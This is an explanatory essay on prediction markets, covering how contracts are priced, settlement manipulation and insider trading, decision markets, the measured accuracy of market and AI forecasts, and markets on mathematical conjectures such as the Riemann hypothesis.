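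The two contracts should have had different prices even among traders who agreed about everything. Let a be the chance that a leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that he dies in office first. A contract that counts death as leaving is worth a + d. Under Kalshi's terms, a death pays the last price π. If the price stays steady until then,

π = a + dπ, so π = a / (1 − d).

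With a = 10% and d = 20%, the first contract is worth 30 cents and the second 12.5. A trader who thought both contracts covered the same claim might buy Yes for 12.5 cents on one exchange and No for 70 cents on the other, expecting a sure dollar for 82.5 cents. The trader makes 17.5 cents if the leader stays or leaves alive but loses 70 cents if he dies, for an average profit of zero.

### When changing the result pays

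Some traders can affect the ruling. Suppose a trader holds N contracts and can raise their chance of winning from p₀ to p₁ by spending c dollars. Doing so pays when

N(p₁ − p₀) > c.

Someone who buys the contracts for this purpose must also cover the price π of each contract, so they need N(p₁ − π) > c. The cost c should include the risk of punishment and the damage to the trader's reputation.

For the inflation contract, c is enormous, because the trader would have to corrupt a statistics agency or move prices across a whole country. For contracts about which words someone will say, c can be zero. At the end of an earnings call in 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words that traders had bet on, and later called it trolling. Changing the result cost him nothing, so he could do it even though the market was worth about 50,000 dollars, far too little to matter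 to a billionaire.

A trader can also change the source used to resolve the claim, without changing the event. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its terms relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. *Mantic Monday* reports that a few hours before resolution a map showed the town as captured, Polymarket ruled Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

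### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The best evidence on manipulation comes from contracts on asset prices, because anyone with enough money can move such a price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays 1 dollar if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price, focusing on the last ten seconds. At first, the contract settled on a single reading of a price that the data service Chainlink compiles from many exchanges. That price closely tracks the one on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, so a trader who held "up" could buy Bitcoin there just before the reading to try to push the price up to the starting price or higher.

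In the model, a push is profitable when it adds more to the contract's expected payoff than the trader overpays for the Bitcoin. In one illustration, a push after an early fall in the price adds 37 cents and costs 27. The manipulator can't do this in every period, because the more often Bitcoin sellers expect late purchases to be pushes, the less they raise their prices in response, and the less a push achieves.

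Ordinary buyers of "up" also lose from this. Sellers can't tell a push from genuine buying, so genuine late buying moves the price less too. In the same illustration, a contract that costs 50 cents pays off only 47% of the time.

The five-minute contract opened on February 12, 2026. Over the next two months, the typical imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period, measured relative to the rest of the period, was about 50% larger than before Polymarket offered such contracts. The increase was almost four times as large in periods when the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents, where pushing the Binance price was most likely to decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if real news had caused it.

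Dai and colleagues then labeled the tenth of periods with the largest late imbalances as manipulated. When the late orders went against a side priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The researchers identified 821 wallets as likely belonging to manipulators. Together these wallets made $8.2 million in the labeled periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

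Those profits call for caution because a wallet qualified only if it had made at least $2,000 in at least five labeled periods. The group was therefore bound to show a profit, and some of its members may just have been lucky. The 34% figure doesn't establish intent, since a large late order can change the result whatever its purpose. Market makers hedging their positions would also trade Bitcoin, but mostly as those positions grew rather than in one burst at the end, and they have almost nothing to hedge when a contract is priced above 90 cents.

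A rule change in August 2026 provided a better test. Polymarket began to settle on an average price, and from August 14 the five-minute contract used a 60-second average. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The table compares 79 days on either side of the change.

| | May 20 to August 6 | August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the late imbalance over the 2025 baseline | 30% | 13% |
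| Size of the increase in undecided periods, relative to other periods | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
| Sides priced at 90 cents or more that lost when a large late imbalance went against them | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| The same sides in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit in labeled periods of the 921 wallets identified before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The second row is the most convincing because only traders who were trying to affect the result had a reason to stop concentrating their orders in the undecided periods. The other changes could have other causes, since averaging makes any late order less powerful and lucky wallets would have done worse later under any rule.

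Dai and colleagues also propose a longer contract. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer periods end close enough to that price for one push to change the outcome. For Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled by the same rule, the late imbalance rose by only 7%, and the price did not reverse afterward. They mention two other options, limiting position sizes and reading the price at a random time.

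### People who already know

Insiders know the answer but don't necessarily influence it, and their trades make the price more accurate. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large bet on Polymarket raised María Corina Machado's price from 4 to 73 cents, and she won the prize. The trader may have found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website. *Mantic Monday* argues that such trades are bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants the information.

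That is true of the single price, but insiders also lead market makers to widen their spreads, which drives away some of the ordinary traders whose losses pay for research. Insider trading may also lead an exchange to close the market. In November 2026, Kalshi suspended betting on Donald Trump's remarks after his teleprompter operator had made winning bets on his speeches (Hartley, 2026, *Kalshi Suspends Betting on Trump’s Remarks*).

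An accurate price can also reveal something that should stay secret. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) recounts that in the hours before the February 2026 strikes on Iran, six new Polymarket wallets bought Yes contracts on an attack for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. Polymarket's trades are public, so Iran could have seen the purchases. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes research by the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which found that two traders copied one such bet with $200,000 and $100,000. The group also found 152 wallets that had won 97.2% of their bets on military markets. That rate is less remarkable if the wallets were identified partly because they had won.

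Nechepurenko tried to measure how much information leaks into a price early. The Information Leakage Score is the share of the total price movement that happens before the news becomes public:

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opens at 10 cents, reaches 40 just before the news and pays 1 dollar, the score is 0.30/0.90, or one third. Good forecasting from public information would produce the same number, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone had inside knowledge.

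The first results were mostly negative. In a pilot study of 725 markets, Nechepurenko used the time of resolution to estimate when the news broke, and the scores did not distinguish these markets from a comparison group. Documented cases of insider trading also tend to involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, which the original score doesn't cover. The price of such a contract normally falls as the deadline approaches without the event happening, so an extended version of the score accounts for how likely the event was at any given time. Nechepurenko concludes that detecting insiders also requires data on the wallets, such as their age and source of funds.

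### Prices that guide a decision

A sponsor can use forecasts from decision markets to choose between options. It opens one market on the result if it chooses A and another on the result if it chooses B, then refunds all bets in the market for the option it rejects.

The prices of conditional markets can mislead even when every trader is honest. In an example from *Mantic Monday*, economic growth would be 5% under a Democratic president and 2% under a Republican one if nobody discovers oil. There is a 25% chance of an oil discovery, which would add 5 points under either president and raise the Republican's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. A Republican victory therefore makes it more likely that someone has found oil. The honest forecasts are growth of 5.3% if the Democrat wins and 3.9% if the Republican does, a gap of only 1.4 points. *Mantic Monday* suggests betting instead on what these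 two prices will be the day before the election. Everyone will know by then whether there is oil, so the expected prices are 6.25% and 3.25%, and the gap is the correct 3 points. Anything that affects both the vote and the economy but is still unknown on that day would still distort the comparison.

A sponsor who decides by the prices alone gives traders a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a company can launch a product in spring or autumn, and will choose whichever date has the higher final price for "the launch succeeds". Each date has its own LMSR market with b = 100. The price is 80 cents for spring and 30 cents for autumn. Laura, who trades last, knows that the true chance of success is 80% in spring and 60% in autumn.

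If she corrects the autumn price to 60 cents, the company launches in spring and refunds her bet, so she earns nothing. But she can first sell spring contracts until their price is 59 cents, and then raise the autumn price to 60. The company then launches in autumn and refunds her spring trades, so they cost her nothing, and she expects to make 19.2 dollars on the autumn ones. The launch now has a 60% chance of success instead of 80%. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm discovered this problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) summarizes their finding that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may still profit by getting a worse option chosen.

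Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Michael Ruberry and Victor Shnayder proved that honesty can be the only best strategy for such a trader only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. If an option has no chance, its bets never count, and a trader can set its price anywhere for free. Their solution is to divide the payments on each option by its chance of being chosen. If that chance is q and the trader's score is S, the expected payment is

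q × (S / q) = S,

so the trader can't gain by changing q.

Suppose the company launches on the date with the higher price 90% of the time and on the other date 10%. Laura corrects the autumn price and leaves spring at 80 cents. If the company launches in autumn, her payment is ten times the usual amount, so she gains 693 dollars if the launch succeeds and loses 560 if it fails. Her average profit, including the 90% of cases in which she gets a refund, is again 19.2 dollars. Pushing spring down to 59 cents would now cost her 10 dollars on average and gain her nothing.

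Sponsors dislike this because they must sometimes choose the option they believe is worse. Reducing the chance of that makes the payments larger. The table shows both effects for the company, with each market starting at 50 cents.

| Chance of choosing the lower-priced date | Overall chance of success | Company's worst loss to traders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | $693 |
| 1% | 79.8% | $6,931 |
| 0.1% | 79.98% | $69,315 |

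The company could limit the loss by reducing b, but that would also reduce the reward for information. With a 1% chance and a worst loss of 69 dollars, b would have to be 1, and Laura would expect to earn 19 cents. Traders must also believe that the company will follow the draw. If the draw picks autumn, the managers have to launch then, even though they paid for prices that favor spring.

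## How accurate market prices have been

The largest comparison of forecasts with outcomes so far, published in PNAS by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead (2026), covers about one million resolved questions. The forecasts came from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. They covered twelve fields and were made from a few hours to several years before the questions resolved. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. This result held on all four platforms and in many of the fields.

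Metaculus combines probabilities that its users enter. Nobody trades, so it isn't a market, and its record can't show what trading adds. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, nevertheless described all the questions as prediction-market contracts. Its abstract ended with the suggestion that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people assume. In the published abstract, the five researchers claim only that the forecasts contain meaningful information about real-world uncertainty, and they mention systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas".

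Prices can be well calibrated overall and still be far off in particular fields, because the errors can cancel. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 70 cents, and half of them concern politics. Le's correction for political prices a week before resolution implies that about 415 of those 500 claims, or 83%, will come true. If only 285 of the other 500 come true, the total is 700, which matches the prices exactly even though they are off by 13 percentage points in each half.

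These errors follow a pattern. Le grouped Kalshi's contracts by field, time to resolution and size of trade, and measured how far each group's prices had to be stretched away from 50% or shrunk toward it to be accurate. A five-term model accounted for 87% of the differences between groups, and for 72% when Le tested it on groups not used to fit it.

A million questions also provide far fewer than a million independent tests, because many questions depend on the same event. An election with ten candidates produces ten contracts but only one result, and one surprising inflation figure can throw off the forecasts for a whole series of contracts set at different inflation levels.

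According to the preprint, forecasts are already well calibrated early on, when information is scarce. But good calibration doesn't require knowing anything about particular claims. If 30% of the claims in a category usually come true, someone who quotes 30% for each of them will be well calibrated years in advance.

### Splitting the Brier score

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes the same objection with sports. In a sport without draws, half of the teams that play win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about which team would win. A market that gave one team in each game a 100% chance and was wrong in 1% of games would be extremely useful, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

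The Brier score can separate these two qualities. Put all claims with the same quoted probability p into one group, and let f be the share of that group that came true. The mean squared gap within the group is then

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the group's calibration error. To split the second, let o be the share of all claims that came true. Averaged over all the claims, f(1 − f) equals o(1 − o) minus the average of (f − o)². The complete score is therefore

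Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − o)² + o(1 − o).

The middle term measures how well the forecasts separate claims that come true from claims that don't. Statisticians call it "resolution", but "discrimination" is less likely to be confused with resolving a contract. The last term is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change.

Three markets cover the same 100 games, of which the home team wins 50. The second market gives the home team an 80% chance in half the games and a 20% chance in the rest. The home team wins 90% of the games quoted at 80% and 10% of those quoted at 20%.

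| Quotes for the home team | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 100% or 0%, wrong in 1% of games | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The second market's prices are off by 10 percentage points in every game, which would look bad on a calibration chart. Correcting them to 90% and 10% would improve its score only from 0.10 to 0.09. Almost all of its advantage over the first market comes from discrimination.

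The uncertainty term makes scores from different exchanges hard to compare. If only 2% of an exchange's claims come true, quoting 2% for every claim gives a Brier score of 0.0196, far better than the second market's 0.10, with no discrimination between claims that come true and claims that don't. A skill score reduces this problem by giving the percentage improvement over a simple baseline. The second market's skill score is 60% compared with quoting 50% every time.

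Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, calculated a skill score of 45.6% over chance for 1,141 markets that the forecasting company Hypermind ran between 2014 and 2026. The average calibration error was below one percentage point. Hypermind has an obvious interest in how it compares with Polymarket and Kalshi, and the three venues priced different claims. Even a skill score can't fully correct for that difference. Half of all coin tosses land heads and half the games in our example end in a home win, but research can improve forecasts only for the games.

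### Elections and one bad miss

Researchers at Vanderbilt University and the exchange Kalshi disagreed about which of these measures to use for the 2024 US election. The researchers examined about 2,500 political markets on Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt, an older American exchange, during the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi's head of media relations replied that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets" and that the right test is calibration.

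Kalshi's objection to the percentages is reasonable. A market that correctly prices many close races at 55% will be on the wrong side in 45% of them. The exchanges also listed different contracts, so some had harder questions than others. But the objection is much weaker against the Brier and logarithmic scores the researchers also used, because both already penalize bad calibration. Judging by calibration alone would ignore discrimination, which is how well prices separate events that happen from those that don't, and is mostly what people who pay for forecasts want.

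Election prices get the most attention when a heavy favorite loses. If a candidate trades at 95 cents on the eve of a primary and that price is right, the candidate still has a 5% chance of losing. Across twenty independent primaries with favorites correctly priced at 95 cents, the chance of at least one upset is 64%.

When a favorite priced at 95 cents loses, the upset is weak evidence that the market is poorly calibrated. Suppose an observer had thought it 90% likely that such favorites win 95% of the time, and 10% likely that they win only 85%. A loss is three times as likely in the second case, so the odds in favor of good calibration fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the observer should now be 75% confident in it. It takes about 220 independent contracts to distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 90% with reasonable reliability, and a whole season of primaries would probably supply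 fewer than that.

One upset is also weak evidence that a rival forecaster is more accurate than the market. If the market gave the losing favorite a 95% chance and a pollster gave the same favorite 60%, the market's Brier score for that race is 0.90 and the pollster's is 0.36, where lower is better. But if the favorite's true chance was 95%, the market would have the better score in nineteen out of twenty such races.

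### Tomorrow's temperature

Daily temperatures allow a much better comparison, because the question repeats every day and professional forecasts of the same number are public. On Kalshi, traders can bet on which two-degree range will contain the next day's high in several cities. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) converts five years of these prices into hourly forecasts for seven American cities and compares them with the leading American and European forecasts.

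The most accurate single public forecast was the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service produces by combining many weather models. By the end of the first hour of trading, the market's forecast had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) about 10% lower than the National Blend's, for example 2.7 degrees instead of 3. The market remained more accurate overnight and into the day itself, and it did better in six of the seven cities.

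Crosier also found that when the National Blend and the market disagreed, the National Blend moved four times as far toward the market between updates as the market moved toward it. Crosier concludes that the official forecast was slow to reflect information that traders had already made public.

Crosier's result shows that the market price is a better forecast than any single public product. A power company needs to know this when deciding how much generation to schedule for tomorrow, because an extra degree on a hot day can raise a city's demand by hundreds of megawatts. Traders don't need private information to forecast better than each product. They can combine the National Blend, the European forecasts and the latest thermometer readings, and a combination is usually more accurate than each of its parts. A careful statistician with the same public sources might therefore do as well as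 the market.

This result is compatible with the biased weather prices that several researchers found on the same exchange, because biases at the two ends of a ladder can cancel in the mean. If the contracts for the coldest and hottest ranges each cost 3 cents when they are worth 2, people who buy them lose a third of their money on average, but the mean temperature implied by the whole ladder hardly changes.

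### Disease outbreaks

Disease forecasting also looks like a good subject for a market. Public health agencies often average several models, but many of these are fitted to the same surveillance data and updated on a fixed schedule, while traders can act on a local news report within minutes.

Researchers doubt that markets forecast outbreaks well, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. After news of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in early May 2026, a Polymarket contract implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. A Kalshi contract on the declaration of an international public health emergency, a lesser step, was priced at 7%.

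Traders may have learned reassuring facts before the price fell, so the fall doesn't prove that 19% was a mistake. But a historical baseline would have suggested a lower figure from the start. Between 2009 and 2024 the organization declared eight international emergencies for all diseases combined, about one every two years, and none was for hantavirus. A single outbreak on a ship would need unusual features to justify a 19% chance of something much worse.

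Market prices are likely to be less accurate for a pandemic next year than for tomorrow's temperature. A trader who misjudges temperatures loses money the next morning and can learn from it within weeks, but pandemics are so rare that a trader could misjudge them for a whole career without finding out. Correcting an inflated price on a claim that resolves at the end of the year also ties up a trader's money for longer, so fewer people bother to do it.

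### Central banks and superforecasters

There is less agreement about how accurate market prices are for interest-rate decisions. Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the professionals in the study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, and Katz told Fortune (2026) that its prices also react to news much faster than surveys do. The New York Fed surveys primary dealers, the banks that trade with it directly, and publishes the results every six weeks, while Kalshi's price can change within minutes. Between surveys, that speed may matter more to a reader than a small difference in accuracy.

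Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that its Superforecasters did better than Polymarket on central bank decisions. The company selects Superforecasters for their records in earlier forecasting contests and sells their forecasts, so it had reason to hope for this result. But it sensibly compared the two only on days when both had a forecast for the same meeting, because a decision gets easier to predict as it approaches. Polymarket had forecasts for the Fed's meetings in March and June 2024 but not for the one that ended on May 1, so the comparison omits that meeting.

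A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) calculated what the difference in accuracy was worth. Trading on the Superforecasters' forecasts would have earned $477 on 6,393 one-dollar contracts, or about 7.5 cents each. That is a large margin for such a heavily watched subject, but taking posted prices on Kalshi costs an average of about 3 cents per contract, which would use up a good part of it.

The number of contracts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Fed, for example, has only eight scheduled meetings a year. Suppose one group of forecasters gives a rate cut 80% for sixty days, and another gives it 60%. If the Fed cuts, the first group scores better on all sixty days, with a Brier score of 0.04 against 0.16. But all sixty results depend on one decision, and a different vote would have reversed them. Kalshi's lead over interest-rate futures came mostly from one meeting, so it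 has the same weakness.

If the Superforecasters really are better, the reason may be who they are rather than how Good Judgment combines their views. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, separated these two explanations using data from a multi-year forecasting tournament. Some participants traded in a prediction market, and others worked in teams and stated probabilities, which the organizers combined. Each method had a large group of ordinary forecasters and a small group of top ones. The top forecasters were more accurate under both methods, and the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

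Atanasov and colleagues also found that LMSR markets gave more accurate forecasts than order-book markets, particularly on questions with little trading, the case Hanson designed the LMSR for.

### Does more money make prices better?

Decker found no consistent tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, although people often take a large trading volume as a sign that a price is reliable. This comparison doesn't show whether more money improves accuracy, because people choose what to bet on. If they bet more on close elections than on predictable ones, the busiest markets will have poor scores even if the money makes their prices more accurate.

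To get around this, Decker used the fact that anyone can follow a Polymarket wallet from one contract to another. Suppose two traders bet against each other on an election that the market prices at 50%. One also trades New York weather, the other basketball. The winner will probably put some of the winnings into the other market they trade. Since each trader was about equally likely to win, whether the extra money goes to weather or basketball is unrelated to how hard those claims are to forecast. Decker repeatedly simulated the results of such bets to estimate how much extra money each market could have expected, and used only the difference between the actual and expected amounts.

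The extra money from lucky winnings didn't change prices in the short run, so it didn't change accuracy, possibly because other traders quickly undo purchases that aren't based on information. Decker is cautious about extending this result to the long run, because the prospect of a larger market may lead people to build better forecasting methods, and that effect can't be measured from lucky winnings.

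Prices may even be less accurate when trades are large. Le found that Kalshi's political prices were pulled more strongly toward 50% when trades were large. The effect was smaller on Polymarket and depended on which version of the data Le used, so it may be particular to Kalshi.

Decker also compared markets with other forecasts of the same events. The markets were consistently more accurate except in sports, where the other forecasts were bookmakers' odds, which also come from a market. In geopolitics, the markets were more accurate than ViEWS, a system from Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Some of the other forecasts were not built to answer the exact question in the contract, and traders can read them before betting.

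### AI forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) defines parity as a statistically indistinguishable score. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in Metaculus's spring tournament. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament. An agent called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621.

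These results compare AI with people, and using them to compare AI with markets takes some care. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and forecasting sites, and the organizers give each entrant the latest market price or crowd forecast for those questions. An AI that repeated this number would score as well as the market did that day. The other half concern data series such as economic statistics, which have no market price to copy, so they better test an AI's own judgment.

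Copying can also be partial and hard to spot. Suppose the market price is 70%, the AI's own analysis suggests 40%, and it reports 67% because it gives the market nine-tenths of the weight. Its score will be close to the market's however good or bad its analysis is. To test the analysis, researchers can withhold the price, or check whether combining the AI's forecast with the price improves on the price alone. The Metaculus tournaments don't show whether the analysis is good either, because an agent with web access can look up a similar contract elsewhere.

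Trading profits are a harder test to pass by copying the market price, because a trader whose forecast always equals the price has no reason to buy or sell and would lose the spread by doing so. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A second founder reported beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blog's author believes both founders.

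How likely is the first result by luck? If every price were right and trading were free, no strategy could raise a trader's average wealth above the starting $35. The chance of ever reaching $2 million would therefore be at most

35 / 2,000,000,

or about 1 in 57,000. Among a million people who all gambled that aggressively, up to 17 might manage it. Far fewer than a million people run AI trading companies, so luck is a poor explanation if the figures are accurate. But successful founders talk about their returns more than failed ones do, and neither account comes with trading records.

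An AI can make a real profit without predicting the world better than the price does. It may react to news faster than other traders, find related contracts with inconsistent prices, or profit by posting offers to traders who overpay for Yes. The growth from $35 is also little evidence of what the same system could earn with $2 million, because large orders soon use up the best offers in most order books.

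Successful AI traders also make comparisons between market prices and AI forecasts harder to interpret. When an agent buys a contract at 60 cents because it values it at 75, its purchases push the price toward 75. The price researchers later compare with AI forecasts then already reflects some of those forecasts.

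## Contracts on mathematical facts

Suppose a team is calculating pi to more decimal places than anyone has published, and will release its results on June 30. A sponsor lists ten contracts, one for each possible value of the last digit calculated, and exactly one will pay.

Like the twin-prime count, this digit is the value of a primitive recursive function, which can be computed using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. All such functions can be built from zero and the step from n to n + 1. Repeating that step gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives powers. A loop can test whether n is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 to n − 1. The class excludes open-ended searches, such as "keep going until you find a counterexample", because they may never stop.

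If a long run of 9s or 0s follows a digit of pi, a slightly better approximation could still change that digit, so the program has to compute more digits. It isn't obvious that this ever ends, but in 1953 Kurt Mahler proved a limit on how close pi can come to any fraction. His limit implies that about 42n digits are always enough to fix the nth, though in practice a few extra digits are enough.

The program always produces an answer, so one side of an ordinary contract is sure to win. The known upper limit on the number of steps helps the contract writer choose a realistic date.

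### Paying for a digit

The sponsor runs an LMSR with b = 100 and a starting price of 10 cents for each digit. A trader who privately runs the calculation and gets a 7 can buy contracts on 7 until they cost almost 1 dollar. The profit approaches

100 ln(1/0.1) = 100 ln 10 = 230 dollars.

Stopping at 99 cents already brings in 229 dollars, from 679 contracts that cost 450 dollars in total.

The calculation is worth running if it costs 150 dollars, but if it costs 300, nobody runs it and the price stays at 0.1 until June 30. That price is still a good forecast, because improving on it would cost 300 dollars. A sponsor who wants the answer early has to raise b above 300/ln 10, or about 130.

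The digits of pi look random in every test people have tried, so someone who has done half the calculation knows no more about the last digit than anyone else. The price therefore either stays where it is or jumps to nearly 1 dollar. The price of the twin-prime contract can move more gradually, because a count up to half the bound gives some evidence on whether the full count will exceed the estimate.

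Two traders may also do the same work. Suppose either could run the 150-dollar calculation. If both do, each has an even chance of finishing first and collecting the 230 dollars, so each expects to lose 35 dollars. If neither can see what the other is doing, then in the symmetric equilibrium, each runs the calculation with a probability of about 70%. There is then a 9% chance that nobody finds the digit and a 49% chance that both pay for the calculation.

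Someone must also run the calculation to resolve the contract. If the sponsor has to do this, they are paying only for an earlier answer. The market is better value when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take months of computer time, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. A proof has the same advantage if its author writes it in a form that a computer can check.

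### True, or proved by a certain year

The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function in the critical strip lie on the strip's center line. It implies tight limits on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. No known calculation was certain to settle it by any date, so a contract on its truth alone might never have paid the sellers.

The philosopher David Corfield discussed a way around this in a 2006 blog post, *Gambling on the Riemann Hypothesis*. A play-money contract on the Foresight Exchange paid if someone proved the hypothesis by 2020. Corfield pointed out that the chance of a proof by then can't exceed the chance that the hypothesis is true, so someone who thought the hypothesis 70% likely to be false would sell at any price above 30 cents. The price had moved a lot over about ten years, and he presumed this was mostly because of signs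 that somebody was close to a proof. He wondered how evidence about the truth of the hypothesis would affect the price.

For a well-supported conjecture, it would hardly matter. Leaving aside risk and waiting costs, the price of "proved by year T" is

chance that it is true × chance of a proof by T if it is true.

Very different beliefs can produce the same price:

| Chance that the conjecture is true | Chance of a proof by T if it is true | Price |
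|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5.1% | 5 cents |
| 50% | 10% | 5 cents |
| 5% | 100% | 5 cents |

The top row shows the case where mathematicians are nearly certain of a conjecture. If new evidence raises their confidence from 98% to 99%, the price rises by 0.05 cents. The price rises by 5 cents if a promising lecture doubles the chance of a proof before the contract resolves.

A sponsor who cares about truth can add a contract on "disproved by T". The two prices together give the chance that someone settles the question in time, and their ratio gives

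price of "proved" / price of "disproved" = (chance true / chance false) × (chance of a proof in time if true / chance of a disproof in time if false).

The ratio of the two prices equals the odds that the conjecture is true only if proofs and disproofs are equally quick to find. Suppose a conjecture is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, a proof has a 5% chance of arriving in time. If it is false, a disproof has a 30% chance, because computers are good at finding counterexamples. The proof contract is then priced at 4.5 cents and the disproof contract at 3 cents, which suggests a 60% chance that the conjecture is true. If any counterexample would be too large to reach, so that a disproof has only a 0.5% chance, the same calculation gives 99%.

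A later deadline shrinks this bias if someone would eventually settle the question either way. In late 2024, the 63 forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* combined to a 92% chance that the answer would be "true" if a proof came by 2100. A year later, in a separate Metaculus question, users expected the solution around 2059 but were very uncertain about the date.

The usual axioms of mathematics can also leave a statement undecided, in which case neither contract would ever pay. A comment on Manifold's *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?* explains that the Riemann hypothesis could be undecidable only if it were true. If it were false, a program that searched ever larger parts of the critical strip on an ever finer grid would eventually isolate a zero off the center line, which would disprove it.

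### Prices before the proofs of 2026

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among the theorems with a computer-checked proof.

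On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast approximation. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. Only days earlier, the central forecast on Metaculus had been 2035, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

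Manifold has several markets on whether AI will solve open mathematical problems. *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses a fixed list from Wikipedia that includes the unique games conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* covers the six problems that were still open, and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* is limited to one company. The listing site Coinrithm gives the price of another Manifold contract, on AI resolving the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. Kalshi has contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its next Millennium Prize. Octagon AI (2026) recorded their prices in April, and Solflare, a crypto wallet, lists their terms and June prices in *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*

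The dates in the table are approximate.

| Claim | Price | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 13% (December 2025), 29% (April 2026) | The rules point to Yes |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% (July 2025) | Needs a journal or the institute to accept a proof |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% (April 2026) | No |
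| AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 42% (June 2026) | Proof released |
| Institute awards a prize before 2027 | 6% (April 2026), 3% (June 2026) | The 2026 proofs can't qualify in time |
| Institute awards a prize before 2030 | 33% (April 2026), 38% (June 2026) | Possible if a journal publishes by the end of 2027 |

The OpenAI contract resolves No because its rules require that outcome if another organization publishes a valid proof first. Its 3% price has an excellent Brier score of 0.0009, even though an AI helped prove the hypothesis before the deadline. A commenter had estimated OpenAI's chance at below 1 in 1,000, even over five years, and said it wasn't worth tying up play money for that long.

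The contract on 129 conjectures counts a collaboration between humans and AI only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he describes guiding the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This account leaves room to dispute whether Claude did more than 90% of the work. OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture is probably a safer basis for resolving the contract Yes.

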